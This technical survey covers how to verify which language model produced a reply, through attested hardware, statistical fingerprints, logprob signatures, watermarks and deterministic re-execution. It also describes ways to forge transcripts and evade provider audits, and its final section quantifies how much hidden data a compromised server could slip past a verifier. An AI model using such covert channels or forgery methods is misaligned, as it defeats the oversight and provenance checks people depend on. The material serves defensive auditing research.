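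The fifth step convinces only the user at the other end of the connection, for the same reason that a TLS recording convinces nobody else. The program must also sign the request and the reply to give the user evidence that can be passed on. Guan suggests this combination, with the protected program as the issuer in AEX. An employee then can't type "Yes." and sign it, because the employee no longer has the key. The signed record can also provide evidence of when and on which machine the output was produced, which a proof computed afterwards lacks.

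Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, apply the idea to gateways that choose among several providers and write the records their own bills are based on. A protected program enforces the client's rules about which models may answer and allows a switch to a fallback only after a failure that qualifies under those rules. It then signs a record of the route, the price and the complete response. In their tests, this added about 0.44 milliseconds to a request at the 95th percentile. The evidence covers the gateway's path but does not show what the provider ran.

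### What the protection costs

Published slowdowns range from about 1% to 40%. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100, a Hopper GPU. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.9%. With a single request, the loss was 15.4%. They consider the 2.9% figure more relevant because providers serve many customers at once.

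Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found a larger loss under load on a machine rented from Google. Users waited 21.8% longer for the first token from a 7-billion-parameter model and 27.8% longer with a 30-billion-parameter one. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower, protected system, or 15.0% and 17.5% of the unprotected system's throughput. They advise operators of similar machines to start by reserving 15 to 25% more capacity.

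Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, traced much of the slowdown to communication. On Nvidia's newer B200, each command from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. Their test program sent about 181 commands per step to produce one token for each of eight simultaneous requests, and protection made it 2.41 times slower. When they recorded all the commands once and replayed them as a single unit, the slowdown fell to 4%. After such tuning, protection reduced the speed of serving a large model by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight, while badly configured systems lost 30 to 40%. Protection hardly affected the arithmetic on the GPU itself. Differences in tuning could also explain part of the disagreement between the H100 studies, but neither measured where the time went.

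Cost is therefore a weak argument against attestation on suitable machines. A stronger argument is that the method works only on particular chips. Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, which compete with Nvidia's AI chips.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat these protections cheaply. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack that uses a custom module costing less than 50 euros. That attack and another, WireTap, worked on an older type of memory. In October, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the method to the current type, DDR5, in *TEE.fail*, using equipment that cost under $1,000. They placed a device between the memory and the motherboard and observed the encrypted traffic. The encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data produces the same encrypted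 text, and the repetitions revealed secrets.

On Intel machines, the secrets included the certified key from the first step of the chain, taken from a machine with fully trusted status. With that key, the researchers could sign any report. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* mentions a forged report with nonsensical measurements that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation while running programs without any protection. Goodin (2025) explains in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that the GPU's report was not tied to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers could present a report from somebody else's GPU. One of the programs was a chat interface for language models, built with a toolkit from Phala, the company that advertises receipts.

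The chip makers did not promise a fix. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no countermeasures for the same reason. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that stronger memory protection would add significantly to the cost of ownership. Nvidia answered that physical security, together with controls such as Intel's, reduces the risk. The attack had just broken Intel's controls, so Nvidia's answer relies mainly on the data center's physical security.

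Whether this matters for a model's output depends on who has access to the machine. A provider that rents servers from a large cloud company would need help from that company's staff or access to the building. A provider that owns its servers can open them at any time, and it is also the suspect in a dispute over a substituted model. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now verify a machine's location or accept only processors on a list of known ones. Both measures require trusting whoever confirms the location. A stolen key also casts doubt on older reports from the same machine, unless an outsider recorded them before the theft.

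Before TEE.fail, Cai and colleagues found that statistical tests on a model's text could not reliably expose a determined provider. They considered protected hardware the most robust defense against substitution in software, but acknowledged that it shifts trust from the provider to the chip maker. Song, who proposes cryptographic proofs that need no trusted party, objects mainly to this shift, because the customer then depends on the maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks. The attacks of 2025 support this objection. Attestation still makes fraud harder, because a provider that wants to swap models has to tamper with a server and keep the staff who did it quiet, instead of just changing a line in a configuration file.

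| Method | Whom the verifier has to trust | What the evidence shows | What a dishonest insider could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed response, as in AEX | The provider or gateway that holds the signing key | This issuer linked this reply to this request | Sign a reply that a person or another model wrote |
| Notarized web session | The notary, and the provider for everything behind its server | The server with this certificate sent these bytes | At the provider, run a different model; at the notary, help a client forge a session |
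| Shared link | The provider | The provider's website displays this conversation now | Change the page or remove it |
| Provider's log | The company that keeps the log and the person who copies it | The company's records contain this conversation | Alter or delete entries before the export |
| Attested hardware with a signed reply | The chip makers, those who reviewed the code, and everyone with physical access to the server | A known program with weights of a known hash produced this reply | Extract a key from a server and sign false reports |

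## Testing a transcript with only public access to the model

Signed records and attested hardware both need the provider's cooperation. Without it, a verifier can only send prompts and read the replies, as any customer can. That is often enough to find out whether a service runs the model it advertises. It helps much less with a disputed transcript, because the verifier can collect any number of new replies but has only one sample from the disputed run.

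### Comparing two sources

The usual approach is to compare the suspect service with a source that the verifier trusts, such as the developer's own service or a copy of the open weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem: given two piles of replies to the same prompts, could both have come from one distribution? They measured the gap between the piles with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a similarity score $k(y, y')$ for two replies, and the score that worked best was the number of positions at which both have the same token. For a trusted source $P$ and a suspect source $Q$, the discrepancy on one prompt is

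$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')].$$

Suppose the trusted source answers the question about the bridge with "Yes", "No" and "Perhaps" at probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The suspect service uses an undisclosed temperature of 0.5, so its probabilities are 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Two answers from the trusted source agree with probability 0.46, two from the suspect service with probability 0.65, and one from each with probability 0.53. The discrepancy is 0.46 + 0.65 − 2 × 0.53 = 0.05. It would be zero for identical sources, but estimates from small samples are rarely exactly zero even then. The verifier therefore shuffles all the replies into two new piles many times and counts how often the shuffled piles differ at least as much as the real ones. If that happens in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, the verifier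 concludes that the sources differ, although in this example the weights are the same and only the temperature differs.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 25 prompts asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten replies per prompt. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected quantized or watermarked versions of a model with a median probability of 77.4%. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but for some pairs of Llama models it missed about a quarter of swaps. The researchers then audited 31 commercial endpoints through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven deviated from Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

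A deviation does not prove fraud, because the provider may have quantized the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in the sampling code. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the output.

### Providers that try to pass

To study providers that try to avoid detection, Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from the text of their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were 48.7% to 51.7% accurate, about the same as guessing (50%), although similar classifiers can tell different models apart about 98% of the time. Gao's test also had trouble with mixed traffic. When one reply in five came from the 8-bit version of a large Llama model, it detected the mixture about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate.

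On smaller models, the test had less than a 20% chance of success even when every reply came from the 8-bit version. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher figure, 77.4%. Theirs is a median over several models and kinds of alteration, so some cases could be well below it, but that may not fully explain the difference.

Checking for identical replies under greedy decoding can't replace statistical tests, because an honest provider would fail. The same model should always give the same reply, but when Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several services and to their own copies of two models, the outputs never matched exactly. The likely causes are rounding and differences in serving software. Asking a model for its name is also unreliable, because a system prompt can tell it to give a different one. If the test uses well-known questions, a provider can recognize them and send only those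 to the genuine model.

Newer audits address some of these tactics. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses requests for random answers to estimate what share of a gateway's traffic goes to a substitute. *KBF* (2026) uses factual questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Across 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the provider money and rejected none of the 16 honest controls. However, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao's test to three unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the samples it evaluates.

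### Fingerprints from single tokens

Language models asked to choose at random tend to favor certain answers, and the favorites differ between models. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked models to name a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 favored 47, and Llama 3.3 favored 53. The full set of probes has ten such tasks, including naming a random city and flipping a coin, each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 questions. Each answer takes about one output token, and Bruckner collected answers from 165 models for $34.44 in total.

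The fingerprint is the distribution of answers to each question. Bruckner compared two fingerprints by averaging the Jensen–Shannon divergence over all the questions. This divergence measures the distance between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Two halves of the same model's answers had a median distance of 0.140, and two different models had a median of 0.463. A verifier accepts a service if its distance from a trusted reference is below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the verifier accepts more services running a different model but rejects fewer honest ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where these two errors are equally common.

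| Questions used | Queries, at 15 per question | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

With these error rates, the test is better for screening services than for accusing them. If 50 of 1,000 services cheat, a test with an error rate of 7.3% catches about 46 of them and also flags about 69 honest ones. The test can still produce good leads. The company Writer sold Palmyra X5 as a proprietary model, but its fingerprint was only 0.141 from that of an open-weight Qwen model, which is about the distance between two halves of a single model's answers. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation.

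Results also depend on which provider runs the model. The median distance between two providers' versions of the same model was 0.227, and 10 of 34 such pairs were far enough apart to look like different models. Bruckner also left out models that always reason before they answer. This gap is growing, since Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, could not switch off reasoning in either Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol. Bruckner argues that a provider would struggle to single out the questions because they blend in with ordinary traffic. But Tian found that a simple classifier recognized 98% of common audit questions, including requests for random numbers, while mistaking only 1% of real user requests for them. Questions in the style of *KBF* were much harder to recognize.

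### From a service to a single reply

All these tests collect new answers from the service, so passing them doesn't show that an existing transcript is genuine. A user could still type a false reply into a screenshot of the service's website. The questions about random numbers can't help check that screenshot, because they need a model to answer them.

The verifier could instead classify the disputed reply by its style, but Tian found that style depends on the conversation as well as the model. In Tian's experiments, a reseller let Claude Sonnet write the first four replies of a conversation and then switched to the cheaper Claude Haiku. A classifier recognized the fifth reply as not Sonnet's 87% of the time when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but only 54% of the time when Haiku took over from Sonnet, because Haiku had picked up the style of the earlier replies. Someone who invents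 the earlier turns of a conversation can presumably shift a genuine reply's style in the same way.

Long conversations can also cause tests to wrongly flag genuine models. Tian asked models random-number questions in the middle of a conversation and compared the answers with ones from new conversations. The comparison flagged the genuine Sonnet in 28% of sessions and a genuine Gemma model in every session. Gao's test, used this way, rejected each of nine genuine models in at least 55% of repetitions.

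Tian's remedy, called LINEUP, compares like with like. The auditor sends the same conversation to the official model $m$ times and ranks the suspect reply among the $m$ official ones by how much it resembles the claimed model's writing. If the suspect reply comes from the official model, every rank is equally likely. With four official replies, an honest reply comes last one time in five, so last place is weak evidence. To keep false alarms at a rate $\alpha$, the auditor can reject a substitute on the strength of one reply with a probability of at most

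$$\min\{1, (m+1)\,\alpha\},$$

which is 25% for $m = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. Four replies from the same session raised detection to 81% in Tian's tests with commercial models, at a cost of 16 official calls, or about $0.45 for Sonnet.

A verifier could run the same comparison on the transcript's last reply. Nineteen official replies would lift the ceiling to 100% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the formula requires almost a million for a rate of one in a million. The official model must also be the same version, with the same settings and hidden instructions. Even a delay of two to four days led Tian's test to reject 3 of 24 honest sessions. A forger who changes one word of a real reply will usually produce a text that ranks somewhere in the middle.

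### Why a model's probabilities lie on an ellipse

The evidence can be much stronger if the service returns probabilities along with the text. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) showed that the probabilities of all candidates for the next token, at a single output step, can identify a model. These are usually given as logarithms, or log-probabilities.

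The signature comes from the last two operations in nearly every current language model. By then, the model has turned the text into a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, with $d = 5{,}120$ in Qwen2.5-32B. A normalization step divides the list by its length. Apart from a constant factor, the result $\hat{x}$ always has length 1, so it lies on the surface of a sphere whatever the prompt was. The model then multiplies each number by a learned factor, adds a learned shift, and multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

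$$\ell = W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta).$$

Here $\ell$ contains the logits, $\gamma$ the factors and $\beta$ the shifts, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. $W$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the same for every prompt. Together they stretch, rotate and move the sphere into a many-dimensional ellipse. This ellipse lies in a lower-dimensional slice of the space of possible logits, just as a comet's orbit lies in a flat plane in three-dimensional space.

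Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry. The verifier removes its effect by subtracting the average from each list, an operation written as the matrix $C$. The verifier then reverses the final layer and measures the length of what remains:

$$\left\| \frac{(CW)^{+} C\ell - \beta}{\gamma} \right\| = 1,$$

where $^{+}$ marks a pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. A length of 1 puts the output on the ellipse.

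A toy model with two hidden numbers $a$ and $b$ illustrates the check. Its logits are $2a$ for "Yes", $b$ for "No" and $-2a - b$ for "Perhaps", with no shift, and a genuine output must satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. A prompt that gives $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$ produces logits of 1.6, 0.6 and −2.2, and probabilities of 71.9%, 26.5% and 1.6%. The verifier takes the logarithms of these probabilities and subtracts their average to recover the logits. Halving the "Yes" logit gives $a = 0.8$, the "No" logit gives $b = 0.6$, and the output passes because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. A forger who wants "No" to look like the most likely answer might swap the first two probabilities. The verifier would then get $0.3^2 + 1.6^2 = 2.65$ instead of 1 and reject the forgery.

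Finlayson and colleagues tried this on outputs from Llama 3.1, Qwen 3, gpt-oss and two versions of Olmo 2 saved close together in training. The model that produced an output was always the closest match, by several orders of magnitude. The check needs neither the prompt nor the rest of the weights.

### What forging costs

A forger who has the weights can easily compute a point on the ellipse, so the signature protects only closed models. The known way to forge a closed model's signature is to collect outputs through the public interface and fit an ellipse to them. An ellipse in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+3)/2$ unknown coefficients, and the forger needs about that many outputs. With $d = 4{,}096$, as in Llama 3 8B, that is 8,394,752 outputs. If the service reveals only a few log-probabilities per request, the forger needs about $d$ requests for each output, so the total number of requests grows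 slightly faster than $d^3$.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the samples would cost about $1,000 for the small babbage-002 model and $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. For a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, they would cost more than $16 million. Fitting the ellipse is even harder, because the time grows with $d^6$, so doubling $d$ multiplies it by 64. Extrapolating from runs with at most 256 dimensions on 64 processor cores, they estimated that fitting would take four years for babbage-002 and about 16,000 years for Llama 3 70B, though they advise caution with such figures.

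This is weaker security than a digital signature provides, because the effort required grows only polynomially. A forger also needs just one new point on the ellipse, and might find it without reconstructing the whole ellipse. The follow-up paper *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) says the earlier work showed only that the ellipse's parameters are hard to forge. Whether someone can forge individual outputs remains open.

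The follow-up derives another signature from how the model ranks tokens by probability, without using the probabilities. A model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible rankings. Finding a different final layer that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the worst cases. This result, too, concerns forging parameters and does not establish how hard it is to forge outputs.

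### A secret ellipse as a shared key

Finlayson and colleagues propose using the ellipse like the secret key in a message authentication code, a tag that only holders of a shared key can create or check. A provider gives its ellipse to a third party, who must be trustworthy because anyone with the ellipse can also forge outputs. If a user later sues over a harmful reply and the provider denies producing it, the third party checks whether the log-probabilities that came with the reply lie on the ellipse.

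Few users could supply the evidence, because the check needs the log-probabilities of at least $d$ tokens (thousands) at each step. OpenAI's API returns at most 20, according to a thread on its developer forum, *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*. With fewer than $d$, the verifier can sometimes rule a model out but cannot confirm it. Workarounds used to reveal the rest, but several providers restricted them because they also let outsiders extract parts of a model. Newer models often return no log-probabilities. One user reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash no longer supply them, although 2.5 Flash did. Another, quoting an OpenAI error message, reports in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that reasoning models do not support them.

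Even with full access, the ellipse authenticates only the list of probabilities, not the choice of token. In the toy example, the genuine list gives "Perhaps" a probability of 1.6%, and the list would be the same whether the model sampled "Perhaps" or a forger wrote it in. Finlayson and colleagues describe a related attack in which the forger collects genuine lists from unrelated requests and arranges them so that their most probable tokens spell out the desired text. They suggest that the provider could keep a database of everything it has produced, or that the verifier could use software to reconstruct the preceding text from a list of probabilities and look for contradictions.

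The reconstruction would not stop a simpler forgery. Some interfaces let the user write the beginning of the model's reply. A forger can type a whole reply, submit longer and longer openings of it, and save the list returned each time. Every list is then genuine and matches the text before it, even though the model did not produce the reply. With greedy decoding, a verifier could detect the forgery wherever a typed token was not the most probable one. With sampling, the verifier would also need the seed.

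### Watermarks

A watermark puts evidence into the choice of tokens, so it survives when someone copies only the text. The provider has to add it during generation. In a 2023 scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the software uses the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list at every step, and raises the logits of the green tokens. Someone who knows the rule can later check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

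Suppose half of the vocabulary is green at each step. An ordinary text of 300 tokens has about 150 green ones, with a standard deviation of 8.7. A text with 210 is 6.9 standard deviations above the average, and a count at least that high happens by chance about twice in a trillion texts. This is strong evidence that software using the rule generated most of the text. It does not identify the prompt, and it may not identify the model, because a provider can use one watermark for several models, as Cai and colleagues note. Short replies provide almost no evidence, because even the two visible tokens in "No." are both green by chance a quarter of the time.

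The count also covers the whole text, so it gives little protection to any single word, and a forger can reverse the meaning of a reply while keeping the watermark. If the forger replaces ten of the 300 tokens, and each list depends on the token before it, the change affects at most 20 positions. In the worst case 190 green tokens remain, a count that occurs by chance only about twice in a million cases.

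Researchers have also forged watermarks in text the provider's model never wrote. They sent many prompts to a watermarked model, recorded which tokens it used unusually often after particular words, and inferred enough of the watermark's hidden rule to write new text that passed the detector. In a comparison of methods, Finlayson and colleagues classified text watermarks as forgery-resistant, but they did not test this.

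Stronger schemes embed a digital signature in the text. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) describes one that splits text into pairs of blocks and uses a signature to tie the second block to the first. A forger cannot produce a valid pair without the provider's private key. But any change to the first block, even a corrected typo, invalidates the signature. The paper conjectures that signatures tolerating small changes are possible, but does not construct one.

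The absence of a watermark proves nothing about where a text came from. The provider may not use watermarks, or may have switched them off for a particular customer. The reply may be too short for a watermark to be detected, or the user may have paraphrased it or had another model translate it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the watermarking step.

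## Re-running the model with its weights

A verifier who has the model's weights can repeat the disputed run instead of comparing the reply with other replies. The verifier also needs the sampling settings, the seed, the code that turns the seed into random numbers, and the full input, including the system prompt and the template that marks where each speaker's turn begins. If the verifier rejects any text that differs from the rerun, an honest provider using ordinary servers would often fail, even with greedy decoding.

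### Why the same run gives different numbers

A computer stores a floating-point number as a limited number of digits and an exponent, and it rounds after each addition. The result can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab give an example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025):

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

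On the left, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of $10^{20}$, so it is lost. On the right, the two large numbers cancel first, which leaves 0.1. Many models use a format called bf16, which keeps only eight binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even numbers. Adding 256 + 1 + 1 from left to right therefore gives 256, because 257 rounds back to 256 each time. Adding the two ones first gives 258. Processors usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the errors smaller but does not remove them.

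A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products for each number it computes. The GPU program that does this, called a kernel, splits each sum into blocks, adds up each block separately and combines the results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together.

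According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a model's output can vary between runs with the same input and settings mainly because the load on the server varies, and the batch size with it. The wording of a reply can thus depend on how many other people are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes a passage from the post saying that services running on CPUs or Google's TPUs have the same problem. Many engineers instead blame the GPU's parallel threads, which finish in an unpredictable order, but the post says this is not the main cause because most kernels give identical results when they repeat the same calculation.

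These differences are tiny and change the text only where two tokens have almost the same score. But one changed token can change everything after it. In the Thinking Machines test, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B answered the same prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and gave 80 different replies. With kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

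Besides batch size, Ong and colleagues list the type of GPU, the software version, the attention kernel and the number of GPUs that share the model as sources of variation. Processing a finished text in one pass also gives slightly different results from generating it token by token, so the verifier adds some noise by using the one-pass method. Still, the noise affects few tokens. When Rinberg and colleagues sent requests with fixed seeds to OpenAI's service and compared thousands of replies, they found differences at only a small number of positions.

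### Deterministic kernels and their cost

A server can avoid the main problem by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch size. The Thinking Machines version took 61.5% more time than ordinary kernels. LMSYS built on it for SGLang, a widely used serving program, and reduced the average slowdown to 34.35%, with individual results between 24% and 46% on the two faster attention kernels. In one test, SGLang's ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs from the same prompt in 50 trials, while its deterministic mode produced the same output every time. The deterministic mode also accepts a seed with each request, so it can repeat sampled replies as well as greedy ones.

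In September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. It also could not guarantee identical results when more than two GPUs shared a model. Support has since widened in vLLM, although vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as being in beta. An earlier version of vLLM's documentation listed only Nvidia's H-series and B-series chips. The current one adds older Nvidia chips, AMD's Instinct series and Intel's GPUs, and a separate edition of vLLM covers two generations of Huawei's Ascend chips. The tested models now include large mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b.

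A verifier should test the setting before relying on it. Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's first version of it on several small models in *Batch-invariance*, and the results still depended on the batch for every model. They did not test the model for which the developers had reported success.

Even a working deterministic mode guarantees identical results only for the same model, software and type of chip. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) expect in *DiFR* that verifiers will still need statistical checks, because providers use several types of GPU and write their own kernels. Exact repetition suits a provider that audits its own servers, or a customer and provider who have agreed on the setup in advance. Whole-number arithmetic, as in Solberg's system, would stop the order of the calculations from affecting the result, but few providers serve models that way.

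### TOPLOC: comparing the largest internal values

TOPLOC tolerates rounding noise by comparing only the internal values that the noise affects least. It uses the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. Ong and colleagues found that rounding mostly disturbs the small values. Across 2,000 prompts, they compared the hidden state at the reply's 2,048th token in the original run with the same state in the check. The exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values and 91.5% of all 4,096.

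The procedure has four steps.

1. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values of the last hidden state and their positions.
2. It encodes them as a polynomial of degree 127, calculated in modular arithmetic, that gives the right value at each position. The polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each. With the modulus, the record takes up 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the full hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B.
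3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the reply through the model in one pass, finds its own 128 largest values, and evaluates the provider's polynomial at their positions.
4. The verifier compares the two sets of values. For bf16, it rejects the record if more than 90 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it compares the remaining digits and rejects the record if they differ by more than 10 units on average or if the median difference exceeds 8.

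These limits leave a wide margin. When Ong and colleagues varied the GPUs and attention kernels, at least 100 exponents always matched, the average difference never exceeded 6.3 and the median never exceeded 4. TOPLOC accepted every honest record in their tests and rejected every record from a different model. It also detected when they secretly added a system prompt, such as one telling the model to praise tacos, and when a provider used bf16 instead of the more precise 32-bit format.

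Smaller changes are harder to detect. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic gave similar results. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC fails to detect quantization with its single set of thresholds for all models. Their fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, compresses the internal values with a random projection and measures the distance between the provider's result and the verifier's. It needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy, and it reliably detects 4-bit weights from two tokens. Neither method checks how the server chose the tokens.

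### Token-DiFR: comparing the chosen tokens

Token-DiFR checks how the server chose each token, and the provider has to send nothing except the text. It is designed for servers that, like vLLM, add seeded noise to the scores. Suppose token $i$ has the logit $\ell_i$, the temperature is $T$, and the seed produces the noise $g_i$. The server picks the token with the highest total

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i .$$

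The verifier computes the logits in a single pass and recreates the noise from the seed. For a token $t^*$ in the reply, the score is the gap between the highest total and that token's total:

$$\delta = \max_i z_i - z_{t^*} .$$

A score of zero means the verifier would have picked the same token. A small score suggests a near-tie that rounding could have decided either way. If the verifier's filters would have removed the token, the score is infinite, and the verifier replaces it with a fixed maximum so that one token cannot dominate the average. The verifier averages the scores and compares the result with averages from known honest runs.

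Karvonen and colleagues found that 99% of the tokens in honest replies matched for the two smaller models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 95% to almost 100% matched, depending on how closely the provider's setup resembled the verifier's. But even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% of tokens matched, because at many positions one token is far more probable than the rest. A single match is therefore weak evidence, and the verifier has to combine results from many positions.

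Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy as AUC, the probability that a faulty sample gets a worse score than an honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also report a stricter version that considers only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%. The results for Qwen3-30B-A3B were as follows.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, strict AUC | Wrong seed, strict AUC | 8-bit attention memory, strict AUC |
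|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.607 | 0.867 | 0.518 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.998 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 |

Many servers save space by compressing the attention memory, which holds intermediate values from earlier tokens. The paper's main claim, an AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, is correct, but a verifier who must keep false accusations rare should check closer to 1,000 tokens. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was much harder to detect, with an AUC of only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens, although the method worked well when the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider.

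The wrong-seed column matters most for disputed transcripts, because a forger who asks the genuine model for a draft gets one generated with a different seed. About 100 tokens are usually enough to detect the difference. A check that ignores the seed is easier to fool. Karvonen and colleagues served a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B and adjusted its temperature until its replies were, on average, as probable as genuine ones. A test based on that average then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the change.

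Customers can use the method on open-weight models today by asking for greedy replies, which need no seed. Karvonen and colleagues tested five commercial services offering Llama 3.1 8B this way, with 2,000 prompts. Groq's score was close to that of the original 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. So the verifier can mistake a small error in the reconstructed input for a different model. A dishonest provider could also run the genuine model only for greedy requests and a cheaper one for the rest.

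Speculative sampling needs a modified check. The server would have to record whether it accepted or replaced each token the small model proposed, and the verifier would need the small model too. Karvonen and colleagues sketch such a procedure but have not tested it.

### One altered word

Suppose the model answers "Is the bridge safe?" with a 300-token reply that begins with "No", and someone changes the "No" to "Yes". The temperature is 1, and the seed gives the following totals for the first token.

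| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.79 | −0.40 | 1.39 |
| No | 1.10 | 1.30 | 2.40 |
| Perhaps | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the provider changed the word and then computed a TOPLOC record from the altered text, the record will match the verifier's values. If a user changed it later, the provider's record still describes the original text, so the verifier's values will differ from the altered word onwards. The difference may be too small for a rejection, since TOPLOC allows 90 mismatched exponents out of 128. Ong and colleagues tested changes that affect the whole reply, such as a different model or system prompt, and give no detection rate for a single changed word.

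Token-DiFR gives the genuine "No" a score of zero and the altered "Yes" a score of 2.40 − 1.39 = 1.01. For Llama 3.1 8B on matching hardware, Karvonen and colleagues found that about one honest token in 1,000 scored above 0.12 and one in 10,000 above 1.93. The verifier's filters wrongly removed another four in 10,000. Between five and 14 honest tokens in 10,000 therefore look at least as suspicious as this "Yes". If such tokens occur independently, 14% to 34% of honest 300-token replies contain at least one. The altered word is a reason to examine the reply more closely, but it doesn't prove forgery.

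The edit is even harder to see in the reply's average score, which it raises by only 0.003. With the wrong seed, the average for Llama was about 0.5. A verifier looking for edits should therefore check the largest scores as well as the average.

The words after the edit can also be evidence. If the reply continues "Inspectors found cracks in two supports", the word "cracks" is probably less likely after "Yes" than after "No", so it may fail the check too. Changing a date or a measurement would leave less evidence in the later words. If the provider used deterministic kernels and the verifier has the same setup, one mismatch is enough to show that the reply isn't genuine, because a genuine reply would have none.

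### How much freedom a dishonest server keeps

A server that knows about the check can still choose freely wherever rounding could have decided between two tokens. Rinberg and colleagues measured this freedom to find out how much secret data, such as stolen weights, a hacked server could hide in its replies. If the verifier would accept any of $|A_t|$ tokens at position $t$, the whole reply can carry at most

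$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t|$$

bits of hidden data. In their experiments, only about 2% of positions left any choice, and they approximate this choice as one between two tokens. A 300-token reply then has about six open positions, which allow $2^6 = 64$ different texts and six bits of hidden data. If nobody checked the reply, a server using Qwen2.5-32B's vocabulary could hide about 5,160 bits in it.

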